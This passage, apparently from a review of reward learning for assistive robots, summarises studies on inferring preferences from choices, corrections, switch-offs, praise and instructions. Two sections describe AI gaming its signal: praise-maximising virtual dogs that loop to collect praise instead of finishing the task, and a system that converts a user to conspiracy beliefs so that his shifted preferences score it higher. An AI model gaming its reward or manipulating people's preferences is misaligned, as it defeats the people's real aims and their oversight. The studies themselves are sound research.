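A learner may also misjudge her own experience. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) simulates people who weigh losses more heavily than gains and overestimate small probabilities, as in cumulative prospect theory. The robot sees what kind of outcome each choice produced, but not how much the person values it. It looks for values that would explain her suggestions given these biases, then chooses the option that looks best under those values without the biases.

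Koller and colleagues ran 300 trials of 300 rounds with two options, and gave the robot the correct description of her biases. These are the average total rewards:

| | Unbiased learner alone | Risk-averse learner alone | Risk-averse learner with robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky option is better | 100.44 | 81.98 | 84.12 |
| Safe option is better | 155.94 | 161.41 | 159.18 |

When the risky option was better, the robot closed only about 12% of the gap, and even that improvement might have been due to chance (p = 0.058). When the safe option was better, her caution helped her, and the robot removed some of it. The method also assumes that her caution is a mistake, so if she really does dislike uncertainty, the robot is correcting a preference instead of an error.

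There is some evidence from real people, though with the roles reversed. *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Pandya, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which 52 people played a game with six slot machines and 30 pulls. They chose a machine, saw a program's suggestion and could then change their minds. People playing alone had an average regret of 23. UCB, a standard program, also had 23 alone, and a version that explored less as the game went on had 22. Yet people paired with that version had 6 points less regret than people paired with UCB. Replacing UCB with a much worse program, which had a regret of 36 alone, did not significantly change the team's regret.

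So a program's skill didn't predict how much it would help, just as a simulated learner's skill hadn't predicted how well she would do with help. People switched to the program's suggestion only about 4% of the time, roughly once per game. Instead, the suggestions influenced their later choices. A robot that expects a person to accept or ignore each suggestion immediately would miss most of its effect on her.

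### What a learner's choices reveal

The robot in the assistive bandit only has to find the best option. If tea runs out, it also needs to know what the person likes second best, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* shows that this can be much harder to infer. If her average regret per round falls to zero, a robot that assumes her last choice was the best one will soon do nearly as well as she does, but it may never learn more about her preferences. For example, someone who has tea every day might like it far more than coffee or might like both equally, and the robot can't tell which, however long it watches her.

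Her mistakes can help the robot estimate her rewards. Suppose her own estimates gradually become correct, but she continues to choose by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. If she ends up choosing tea 73% of the time and coffee 27%, the robot can infer that tea's reward is higher by ln(0.73/0.27)/2, or about 0.5. Her early choices reflect mistaken estimates, but they make up a shrinking share of the record. The robot's estimate is still poor for anything she hardly ever chooses.

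*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) describes how slowly an observer learns about the options that a good learner rejects. It cites a proof by Guo and colleagues that the error in an option's estimated reward can't shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of times the learner tries it. The number of times a good learner tries a bad option grows only roughly as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the observer would have to watch 100 million rounds instead of 100 to halve this limit on the error.

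Petriconi and colleagues therefore try to recover her current beliefs, which drive her choices even if they are wrong. In one version of their model, she chooses option a with probability Φ((μ_a − κ)/σ_a), where μ_a is her current estimate of the option's reward, σ_a is her uncertainty about that estimate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and κ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer can calculate σ_a from how often she has tried each option if it knows how uncertain she was at the start and how much the rewards vary.

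Suppose σ is 0.2 for both tea and coffee, and she chooses tea with probability 84%. Her estimate for tea is then one σ above κ and her estimate for coffee is one σ below, so she thinks tea is better by 0.4. If the observer is wrong about the 84% by half a percentage point, the inferred gap changes by less than 0.01. But if she chooses tea 99% of the time, the same error changes it by about 0.1. The observer can therefore infer the gap accurately mainly while she is still exploring. It also needs a good estimate of her probabilities in each round, which it can't get from a single choice.

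### Helping her find out

A robot can learn from which options a person chooses to explore. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025), 25 people designed signals for a small wheeled robot, such as a sound to show that it had found something. They could look through up to 100 options at a time and try any of them on the robot. When a person tries a sound, it suggests that something about the sound matters to her, even if she doesn't like it.

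Dennler and colleagues trained a network to give similar descriptions to options that a person had tried and different descriptions to those she had passed over. In a test with 42 new people, a robot that used these descriptions learned their preferences from fewer rankings than one whose descriptions came from the videos, sounds and movements alone.

An assistant can also explore on her behalf, as Chan and colleagues' robot did in its first phase. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater they might buy, and every participant was unsure about at least one. People could state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for a technical explanation. Repeating the question would presumably have helped much less.

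Saracay and colleagues then built a shopping test in which simulated customers form preferences only when the assistant shows or explains the right thing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when given all the preferences at the start, but customers who had to form them over five turns ended up with the right item only 27.6% of the time. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any product category, although newer ones may do better. Sometimes the right item was on the list, but the customer still didn't know enough to pick it.

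*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to give this kind of help. Its simulated users begin with a vague goal, such as a poem about an animal, and can't ask for a tabby cat until a draft or question brings them closer to the idea. The model earns a point for each more specific wish it helps the user discover and is penalized for long replies. Instructing models to help users this way, without training, had mixed results. One model asked clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer, and its discovery score on drawing tasks fell from 45.6% to 40.0%. In a study with 75 people, users were more satisfied with the trained model and spent less time with it.

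Both simulations assume that a preference never changes once formed, and that the assistant only uncovers tastes the user was already somewhat disposed towards. Kim and colleagues note that someone with no initial direction might construct her goals entirely from what the assistant shows her, which would give the assistant much more influence.

### When her preferences change

Suppose the person who disliked her first cup of tea is asking for tea every day a month later. She may have discovered that the first cup was unrepresentative, or she may have acquired a taste for tea. The assistive bandit allows only the first explanation, since its average rewards are fixed. If the second is right, the robot's experiments have changed what she wants, and it is not obvious whether the robot should serve her old preferences or her new ones.

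Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem by allowing the robot's actions to change θ. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates it at +100. If each step counts according to his preferences at the time, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −100 + 9 × 100 = 800, and the system should convert him whenever there are more than two steps.

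Judging everything by his initial preferences avoids this, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives. Each either rewards some influence that seems undesirable or is so cautious that the system may do nothing in many situations. The formal description alone may not show whether an influence is undesirable, because the same numbers could describe a system that helps a person overcome a prejudice.

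Changing preferences are easier to handle if the robot doesn't influence how they change. In the repeated game of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, θ can change every round, but the sequence of values is fixed before play begins. They prove there are fundamental limits on what the pair can learn if θ can instead depend on earlier rounds, as an acquired taste for tea depends on how much tea the robot has already served.

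## Rewards, corrections and instructions as signals

The person in the assistive bandit can only make requests. People who live or work with a robot will also push it, praise it, tell it what to do and sometimes switch it off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a robot can interpret many such signals in the same way, as a choice the person made from a set of options. The robot has to know what else the person could have done and which robot behaviour each option stands for.

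### One formula for many signals

Let C be the option set. Each option c stands for some behaviour of the robot, written ψ(c), which Jeon and colleagues call its grounding. R(ψ(c); θ) is the total reward of that behaviour. The person chooses c with probability

P(c | θ, C) = exp(β · R(ψ(c); θ)) / [sum over all options c′ in C of exp(β · R(ψ(c′); θ))]

This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to what the robot would do instead of what the person does. Jeon and colleagues also offer a justification for the rule. If we know only how far someone's choices fall short of the best option on average, the Boltzmann rule is the most random pattern of choice that fits, so it assumes nothing else about her.

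The signals differ only in C and ψ:

| Signal | What she could have done | What her choice stands for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Shown any possible path | That path |
| Comparison | Picked either of the two paths on offer | The path she picked |
| Physical correction | Pushed the robot in any direction, by any amount | The planned path, bent to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Switched it off or let it continue | The path so far, followed by standing still; or the whole planned path |
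| Praise or criticism | Given either one | What the robot did, for praise; what she expected it to do, for criticism |
| Instruction | Given any other instruction | A random choice among the paths that comply with it |

When the person gives a demonstration, the options are whole paths, and the formula becomes ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). The formula also covers evidence that people give unintentionally. For example, if a carpet is spotless in a house where people have lived for years, they have probably been walking round it, and the robot should too.

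Even a reward function written by a programmer can be treated as a signal of what the programmer wants. In the textbook example of a vacuum robot, the designer rewarded the robot for cleaning up dirt. If the designer had tested it only in rooms where it couldn't dump the dirt back out, a reward for clean floors would have produced the same behaviour. The robot should therefore treat the written reward as evidence, and allow that the designer may want clean floors rather than as much dirt as possible cleaned up.

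### A push with three options

Suppose a robot arm is about to lift a cup of coffee high over a person's laptop on its way to her. She might mind coffee passing over the laptop, mind it being lifted high, or mind neither. Whichever she minds costs her 3, and any push costs her 1 because it delays the coffee. She has three options:

| Option | Resulting path | If she minds the laptop | If she minds the height | If she minds neither |
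| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the arm alone | High, over the laptop | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Push it sideways | High, round the laptop | −1 | −4 | −1 |
| Push it down | Low, over the laptop | −4 | −1 | −1 |

Let β = 1, and suppose the robot initially gives each possibility a probability of 1/3. If she minds the laptop, she pushes sideways with probability e⁻¹ / (e⁻³ + e⁻¹ + e⁻⁴), or 84%. If she minds the height, the probability is 4%, and if she minds neither, it is 21%. Bayes' rule then gives the first row below. The other rows come from the same calculation, using the option set for each signal. For the last row, assume that switching the arm off before it lifts the cup gives her a reward of −2, because she gets no coffee.

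| What she does | Minds the laptop | Minds the height | Minds neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushes the arm sideways | 77% | 4% | 19% |
| Leaves it alone | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Is asked to compare, and prefers "high, round the laptop" to "low, over it" | 64% | 3% | 33% |
| Switches it off, when her only alternative was to let it continue | 46% | 46% | 8% |

When she switches the arm off, the robot can be fairly sure that something was wrong with its plan, but not what. Her choice between the two paths helps the robot tell whether she minds the laptop or the height, but it leaves the chance that she minds neither at 1/3, because someone who minds neither would pick at random.

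Doing nothing is also informative, since she could have pushed.

The model assumes she chooses each push for the path it produces. If she shoves the arm much further than necessary to make her point, this robot will still take the push literally and conclude that she wants cups kept that far from laptops.

### When the robot assumes the wrong options

Now suppose she left the arm alone because she was holding a baby. She had only one option, so the robot should learn nothing from her inaction and still assign a 33% probability to her minding neither. If it assumes she had all three options, it will raise that probability to 72% and carry the next cup over the laptop with more confidence.

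*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines the errors a robot makes when it is wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its opening example, a shopper buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper, fuller bag beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

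If the person does something outside the robot's option set, the robot can at least tell that its model is wrong and fall back on some safe behaviour. The dangerous errors are the ones where her choice is on the robot's list but the rest of the list is wrong. To see how much these matter, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating paths across grids with lava, giving the person and the robot different option sets. They measured the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options. Each row covers 24 cases:

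| Where the best path was | How the two sets were related | Average loss | Worst loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In both sets | They overlapped | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Only in the robot's set | The robot's set contained all of hers | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Only in the robot's set | They overlapped | 2.1 | 24.7 |

The median loss was zero in every row, because the error often left the robot's behaviour unchanged. But in the last row, the robot could conclude the opposite of the truth. In one case the person could choose only between two long paths full of lava, and she picked the one with slightly less. Every other path on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that she liked long journeys and lava.

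Errors can also cancel out. Freedman and colleagues proved that if the person would make the same choice from either set, swapping her set with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain. The average loss is therefore zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

These simulations suggest that designers should lean towards a large option set, which makes the worst kind of error less likely. The drawback is that a large set will include things the person couldn't have done, as in the example of the person holding the baby. The sets in these simulations were also mostly random, whereas people overlook options for particular reasons. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so never thought of a path that avoided the lava altogether. This one omission reduced the robot's reward by 0.67, when reaching the goal was worth 2.

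When a person can give several kinds of signal, the option set should arguably include the kinds she didn't use. If she could have pushed the robot's arm but switched the robot off instead, then probably no push would have helped. Jeon and colleagues simulated a person who could either correct a robot or switch it off. In one layout, every possible correction led through lava, so she switched the robot off, and a robot that took the unused corrections into account became more confident that lava was bad. In another layout, she corrected the robot, and it could infer from her not switching it off that reaching the goal mattered to her.

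A robot can learn from a person's choice of signal only if she picks the right kind for the situation. When the simulated person picked at random, a robot that treated her choice as informative did markedly worse. Jeon and colleagues advise against treating the choice as informative for such people, who probably include anyone who hits the off switch because it is the only control she remembers.

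### Praise as a message

People don't seem to give praise as if the robot will treat it as reward and collect as much as it can, though this is the obvious way to use praise in reinforcement learning. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested this in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* by having people train virtual dogs.

The dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid of tiles, and the house is at the top right. A path leads up the left side and along the top, and the other four tiles are a garden that the dog must stay out of. The correct route is up, up, right, right.

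Suppose the owner praises every correct step (+0.5) and scolds every wrong one (−0.5). Leaving the garden for the path counts as correct. A dog that goes straight home gets four praises, worth 2. It could instead go up, up and right, step down into the garden, step left back onto the path, and then go up, right and right into the house. That earns seven praises and one scolding, worth 3. If nothing makes the dog go home, it can earn more by circling forever, since each four-step loop brings three praises and one scolding, worth 1.

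The owner could prevent this by rewarding the dog only when it enters the house, or by punishing wrong steps enough that the loop gives no net reward. She could also take back the reward for reaching a tile when the dog leaves that tile, as Rawat and Rust's formula implies.

A learner that treats praise as information has no such problem. It keeps a belief b(π) about which policy π the teacher wants, and updates it after each piece of feedback f:

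b_new(π) ∝ P(f | s, a, π) · b(π)

If this dog is scolded for stepping into the garden, it concludes that the step was wrong, so it does not go back in to earn praise for leaving.

So the experimenters could tell which kind of learner people had in mind by checking whether their feedback created profitable loops. In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take one step each, which together covered every possible move. They responded to each step on a scale that ran from a mild electric shock through scolding, nothing and praise to treats. They also said which sequences of feedback a dog would prefer to no feedback, and 35 of them thought it would accept two scoldings to get four praises.

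Judged partly by these answers, 36 of the 39 participants had created at least one loop that a dog would find worthwhile. The six-step loop round the garden earned an average of 1.2 points. An earlier report on this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), counted only one participant whose feedback suited a dog that maximises reward.

Perhaps people had created loops because praise and scolding are words, which naturally seem like messages. To test this, the experimenters repeated the study with 80 new people. Half used a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and half used a purely verbal one. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the physical group and 35 of the 40 in the verbal group. In a separate study, *Punishment*, people expected a punishment that imposed no loss on the offender to work as well as one that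 did, provided that it sent a message.

People gave less praise as a dog improved. In one experiment, 41 people trained a dog programmed to get better and then perform perfectly for seven days. When it finally walked the six-step loop, its average net reward was only 0.19, which could have been due to chance. But people were still praising each correct step, and a dog might have earned a net reward from other loops.

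In the most direct test, 180 people each spent ten days training a dog that really learned. Four of the six algorithms controlling the dogs maximised praise, and the other two inferred what the teacher wanted. People taught all six kinds of dog to stay on the path. They could teach the whole task to dogs that inferred their wishes, but dogs that maximised praise tended to walk about on the path collecting praise instead of entering the house.

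All six kinds of dog learned the task from a simulated teacher that rewarded only arrival at the house and punished steps into the garden or backwards along the path. But the human teachers didn't reduce their praise when a dog exploited it, and they praised the two kinds that planned ahead slightly more. Neither removing the dogs' random moves nor replacing the dogs with children helped.

These experiments give strong evidence that a robot should not simply maximise praise, but it is less clear how the robot should interpret praise. In the first experiment, 15 people praised correct steps and punished wrong ones, as the messaging model predicts. Another 16 praised any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. A robot that takes all praise to mean "that was the right step" would misunderstand the second group. The robot may therefore have to estimate how each person praises,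 as Losey and O'Malley's robot estimates teaching strategies.

Jeon and colleagues' version adds the person's expectations. It compares what the robot did with what she expected it to do:

P(praise) = exp(β · R(done; θ)) / [exp(β · R(done; θ)) + exp(β · R(expected; θ))]

With β = 1, she praises the robot 88% of the time when it does better than she expected by 2 units of reward. When it does exactly as well as she expected, she is equally likely to praise or criticise it. This could explain why people praise a dog less as it improves. It also means the robot has to keep track of her expectations, which she may never state.

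### What a push on the arm stands for

A person pushes the arm at one moment, and the robot has to work out how she would want the rest of the path to change. In the coffee example, we skipped this step by treating a sideways push as a path round the laptop. The robot can fill in the path by keeping its start and end fixed, moving the point where she pushed, and bending the rest as smoothly as possible. Suppose a path has five points and she pushes the middle one 10 cm to the left. If the robot minimises the sum of the squared differences between the shifts of neighbouring points, the points move left by 0, 5, 10, 5 and 0 cm.

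Robots could already adjust their paths after a person pushed them, but most learned nothing from the push and would make the same mistake next time. Jeon and colleagues credit Bajcsy and colleagues (2017) with treating the push as evidence about reward. Bajcsy and colleagues' robot compares the path changed by the push with its original plan and updates the weights of its reward function during the task. The later paper *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2022) develops the same approach.

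However, one push changes many things at once. Dragging the arm away from a laptop may also take it further from the edge of the table, lengthen its path and change its posture. If the robot adjusts the weight of every feature that changed, it may learn that the person likes long paths. Bajcsy and colleagues found in 2018 that updating only the feature that changed most reduced this unintended learning. That helps when the biggest change is the one the person cared about, which may not be the case if the laptop is close to the edge of the table.

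*Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the person move the laptop instead of the arm. The robot replays the same motion while she rearranges the scene in a virtual or augmented display, until she finds the motion acceptable. The motion's path length, speed and posture stay the same, so the robot can attribute her edit only to the object she moved. She can also change an object, for instance by replacing an empty cup with a full one, or express preferences unrelated to the robot's motion, such as keeping a cup on the table away from a laptop.

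In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the person's options are now the ways she could rearrange the scene, and each stands for the robot's planned motion in the rearranged scene. The system learns from a trace, a series of positions that leads from a bad situation to an acceptable one. A neural network learns to score how bad each situation is, and the score should fall steadily along the trace. One version of the network receives each object's position relative to the robot's hand, so moving the laptop left changes its input in the same way as moving the hand right. It can therefore learn from traces of moving objects and traces of the moving hand.

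Ngui and colleagues tested the idea with a cup beside the laptop, where the robot needed to avoid only the laptop. When people corrected the robot by moving the arm, none of the networks learned which object to avoid, and all of them learned to avoid the area where both had stood. When people corrected it by moving the laptop, the network given relative positions learned roughly the right rule. Two others, which had to learn the spatial relations from the data, avoided too wide an area. But those two were better at learning that the robot should avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup.

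The researchers made all of these traces themselves, and they knew exactly what the system needed. They plan to study whether ordinary users would choose to correct the arm or the scene. Moving a virtual laptop is easy, but someone who sees real coffee approaching a real laptop will probably grab whichever is closer.

### Instructions and descriptions

A robot that takes an instruction literally can obey it and still be useless. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water", which a robot can follow perfectly by never moving. A person would understand that if the speaker had wanted the robot to stay still, she would have said so.

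The formula captures this reasoning because it compares what the person said with what she could have said. Suppose she tells a robot "Keep off the grass", which allows it either to stay put or to run an errand by the pavement. She could also have said "Stay there". The behaviour she wants is worth 4 to her and the other is worth 0. "Keep off the grass" is therefore worth 2 on average, whichever behaviour she wants. "Stay there" is worth 4 if she wants the robot to stay put and 0 if she wants the errand.

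With β = 1, someone who wants the errand says "Keep off the grass" 88% of the time, and someone who wants the robot to stay put says it 12% of the time. If the robot initially considers the two wishes equally likely, it should now be 88% sure that she wants the errand, so it should go. Jeon and colleagues point out that for language their formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard account of how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond her literal words.

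An instruction specifies what to do, usually here and now, while a description conveys what the person cares about or what the world is like. In the tile experiment from *Showing versus Doing*, white tiles are safe and each of three other colours may be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible reward functions. If a person tells a robot "Take the white tiles", it will cross this grid safely. But taken literally, her instruction is good advice under all eight reward functions, so the robot can't rule any of them out. On a grid with no white route, it would have to guess.

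If she says "Orange is dangerous", four of the eight possibilities remain, and the robot can use that fact on every later grid. On this grid, it may still walk into a dangerous purple tile. She would need three such sentences to settle every colour, whereas one instruction was enough to get the robot across. So an instruction suits a robot with one task to do soon, while a description suits one that will have to act alone in places she can't foresee.

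A robot can also learn from a person's choice of instruction. If she told it to take the white tiles when a route over orange tiles was shorter, the orange tiles are probably dangerous. But if the white route was the shortest anyway, her choice is no evidence about orange.

Descriptions need a different grounding, because "Orange is dangerous" doesn't pick out a particular path. One natural choice is to ground the sentence in what the robot would do if it believed it, in all the situations where she expects to use the robot. Jeon and colleagues treat a reward function written by a designer this way. The robot must then guess which situations she has in mind. If she is thinking only of today's grid, and it has no purple, she may not mention purple, and the robot shouldn't take her silence as a sign that purple is safe.

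The robot must first determine which behaviours comply with a sentence. Jeon and colleagues considered this a key difficulty in 2020, and language models now handle much of it. The remaining difficulty is that a model can interpret every word correctly and still infer the wrong thing about what a particular speaker leaves out, as with the incomplete instructions in Bila and colleagues' block-building test.

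### What each signal pins down

Signals are easier to compare if we assume that the teacher never makes mistakes. Each signal then shows that one path is at least as good as another. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each comparison becomes an inequality that the weights must satisfy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses these inequalities to measure how much uncertainty each kind of signal removes. The measure is the proportion of possible weights that remain after a given number of signals.

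A demonstration gives many inequalities, because at every step the chosen action must be at least as good as each of the others. The other signals give one inequality each. In a small grid with two features, demonstrations left the least uncertainty about the reward for every number of signals from 1 to 20. Comparisons did nearly as well after 15 to 20 signals. Corrections and switch-offs stopped helping far sooner, because each new one tended to repeat what earlier ones had shown.

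With unlimited signals the order changes, and comparisons pin down the most. However many perfect demonstrations the arm's owner gives of carrying coffee round her laptop, the robot can't tell from them whether spilling coffee on the laptop would be worse than spilling it on the carpet, because she never demonstrates either. She can settle the matter with one comparison. The last column below gives the average number of different environments that Larian and colleagues' teaching algorithm needed for each signal, over two sets of simulated grids:

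| Signal | What it can't settle, even in unlimited numbers | Environments needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration | Which of two bad paths is worse | 4.9 |
| Comparison | Only what no pair of paths in that environment can show | 6.9 |
| Correction | How paths with different starting points compare | 6.9 |
| Switching off | Much beyond the features found along a single path | 8.9 |

Because a single environment can't reveal every preference, the algorithm first picks the environments that together allow the most distinct inequalities, then picks signals within them. The rewards it taught led to almost no regret in environments new to the robot, while signals picked at random with the same budget led to clearly more.

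The ranking of signals also depends on who picks them. When the signals were random, switching the robot off worked better than comparing two paths in the grids with lava. The teacher switched the robot off when it was about to enter lava, the event that mattered most, whereas two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched.

Larian and colleagues treat a correction as a choice between just two paths, the robot's and the corrected one, which probably underestimates how much the correction reveals. If the coffee robot did the same, it would assign a 19% chance, after a sideways push, that the person minds the height. That chance is 4% when the robot considers that she could have pushed down instead.

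Jeon and colleagues found a similar order in 2020, when they let a simulated robot choose whether to ask for a demonstration or a comparison. Demonstrations were best at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later for fine-tuning. Using both reduced regret further than demonstrations alone, and did so in fewer rounds than comparisons alone.

In both studies, though, the teacher was a program that made no mistakes, and each signal counted as one query. Guiding a real arm through a good demonstration might take a person several minutes, while comparing two paths takes only as long as watching them, and pressing the off switch takes about a second. Neither study measured how much a robot learns per minute of a person's time, and by that measure the order could be quite different.

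## How a robot can help a person teach it

A real person usually can't work out what the robot believes, although the person in an assistance game always can. Suppose she guides a robot arm across a table several times to teach it to carry her coffee. She keeps the cup upright every time but pays little attention to how close it passes to her laptop. The robot may now be sure that the cup should stay upright but have no idea whether its distance from the laptop matters. If she doesn't know this, she may well use her next demonstration to teach the robot to keep the cup upright again.

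The robot can help by giving her a better idea of what it still needs to learn:

| What the robot does | What she finds out | What she is likely to do next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carries the cup the way it thinks best | How it would behave now, but not which parts it is unsure of | Correct whatever looks wrong to her |
| Says what it is unsure of | Which feature to teach | Give a demonstration that concentrates on that feature |
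| Asks her to choose between two paths | Something about what it knows, if she can work this out from the paths | Pick one, without having to move the arm |

### Finding the neglected feature

Before the robot can say what it is unsure of, it has to detect that the person neglected a feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. If she was controlling the distance to the laptop, it should be similar each time, so if it is 10 cm in one demonstration and 50 cm in the next, she probably wasn't controlling it.

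How much variation counts as "a lot" depends on the feature. The robot therefore simulates people who attend to different combinations of features, and records how much each feature varies when they attend to it and when they don't. Suppose the variation it sees in the laptop distance is six times as likely if she neglected the laptop as if she attended to it. If the robot started out thinking the two were equally likely, it should now be 6/7, or 86%, sure that she neglected it. This calculation treats the features as independent, which isn't quite right, because steering the cup away from the laptop may bring it closer to her.

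The robot still can't tell why she neglected the laptop. She may not mind where the cup goes, or she may have had too much else to think about. Merker and colleagues represent this by giving each feature its own rationality coefficient:

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp([sum over all features i of β_i · θ_i · φ_i(τ)])

Here φ_i(τ) is the total of feature i along the path τ, θ_i is how much she cares about it, and β_i is how carefully she attends to it. If β_i is 0, the model predicts the same paths whatever θ_i is, so the robot can't learn θ_i from more demonstrations like these and has to ask for a different kind.

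The robot names the feature it is uncertain about and asks the person to focus on it. Before the robot asks, a language model removes features that a typical person would consider unimportant, such as the distance to a fork on the table. This avoids pointless requests, but as a result the robot may never ask about an unusual preference.

The robot then treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the feature it named, and the original ones mainly as evidence about the other features. A robot that interprets demonstrations literally may be safer when it is unclear whether the person is teaching, but this robot asked the person to teach it about a specific feature.

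In simulations, the robot started with 10 demonstrations in which the simulated person neglected one or two features, and then received up to five more. It generally recovered the person's reward function faster than robots that asked about random features. The simulated people matched the robot's model of them exactly, attending to the features the robot named and ignoring the rest.

### Three ways of asking for a demonstration

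Merker and colleagues also tested the requests with 12 people and a real robot arm. The participants guided the arm as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. The experimenters told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people.

Each participant worked with the robot in three conditions. It asked for demonstrations with no guidance, or first carried the mug the way it thought best, or first named the feature it was unsure of. In each condition, the participant gave three demonstrations to a robot that lacked information about keeping away from people, and three to one that lacked information about the laptop. The experimenters added these to a fixed set of earlier demonstrations and measured how much better or worse the robot's preferred paths became. In the table, a change of 1 would be the whole difference between the worst and best test paths:

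| Before asking, the robot | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the uncertain feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Of the three approaches, only naming the feature improved the reward, and its advantage over the other two was statistically significant. There were no statistically significant differences in workload or preference.

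However, most of this advantage came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When it had named a feature, it gave that feature more weight than the others. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about as much as in the other two conditions. When all three conditions used the weighting, the differences between them were no longer significant. So naming a feature seems to have helped mainly because the robot could then interpret the demonstrations as being about that feature.

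When the robot named a feature, most people said they had concentrated on it, whereas those who had only watched the robot move often concentrated on the wrong one. But people who were told which feature to focus on also became less careful about the others. When the robot asked about keeping away from people, the distance to the laptop varied 3.4 times as much between participants as it did without guidance. A robot that gave every feature equal weight could mistake this carelessness for a preference.

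The request was also ambiguous. When the robot said it was uncertain about the distance to the laptop, some people demonstrated a reasonable working distance and kept the mug closer than they otherwise would have. Others kept it as far away as they could. The researchers suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour.

The robot in this experiment always named the right feature because the experimenters had chosen it. The study therefore tested the request with real people but tested the method for finding the neglected feature only in simulation.

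### Choosing a question

A person who found it hard to watch the laptop while guiding the arm may find it just as hard the next time. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead asks the person to choose between two paths.

The robot first uses the earlier method to judge how well the demonstrations taught each feature. If they taught it reliably, the robot keeps what it has learned. If she neglected the feature, the robot discards what it has learned and treats its weight as unknown. If the language model considers the feature irrelevant, the robot assumes that its weight is close to zero. It then asks the question Q with the highest expected information gain:

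gain(Q) = H(θ) − [sum over possible answers q of P(q | Q) · H(θ | q, Q)]

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. If the robot gives one of two possibilities probability p, then H = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p). This is 1 bit when p is 1/2 and 0 when the robot is certain.

Suppose the robot is 95% sure that the person wants her coffee to go round the laptop instead of over it. It has no idea whether she wants the cup to pass close to her, where she can reach it, or to stay well away. Whichever question it asks, she will pick the path she prefers nine times in ten. These are the robot's uncertainties about the matter in question:

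| Question | Before her answer | After her answer, on average | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round the laptop or over it? | 0.29 bits | 0.17 bits | 0.12 bits |
| Close to her or well away? | 1.00 bits | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The robot should ask the second question, which is worth more than four times as much.

The robot might not do so if it trusted the demonstrations too much. Suppose she brought the cup close to herself each time without thinking about it, and the robot is now 90% sure that she likes it close. The robot then expects only 0.21 bits of information from the second question. If it asks anyway and she picks the path that keeps the cup well away from her, its belief that she likes the cup close falls only to 50%. After the same answer, a robot that had discarded the accidental lesson would be 90% sure that she wants the cup kept away.

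Merker and colleagues compared the two approaches in simulation, with a robot arm carrying either coffee or a sharp utensil. After five questions, discarding unreliable lessons increased the reward by 13.0% on average. The largest increase was 30.8%, after four questions when the person had neglected two features. But when the robot mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one, it discarded useful information and started at a disadvantage.

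Twelve people then answered questions about simulated coffee deliveries, ten for each of two tasks. In some conditions, the robot discarded the unreliable lessons, and in some it named the feature it was unsure of and asked people to focus on it. After ten questions, each change had improved the reward by a similar amount, and using both improved it more than their separate effects would suggest. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the workload from about 25 to 17 out of 100.

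The faulty demonstrations came from a simulated person, not from these participants, and the robot knew which feature the simulated person had neglected. No one has yet shown that the whole sequence works with real people, from their demonstrations to the robot's diagnosis and questions.

Answering questions was physically much easier than guiding the arm. People who answered questions rated the physical demand at 4 out of 100, while participants in the earlier study who gave demonstrations after an explanation rated it at 32. Overall workload was also lower for answering questions, at 17 compared with 24, but that difference could have been due to chance.

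### What a question tells the person

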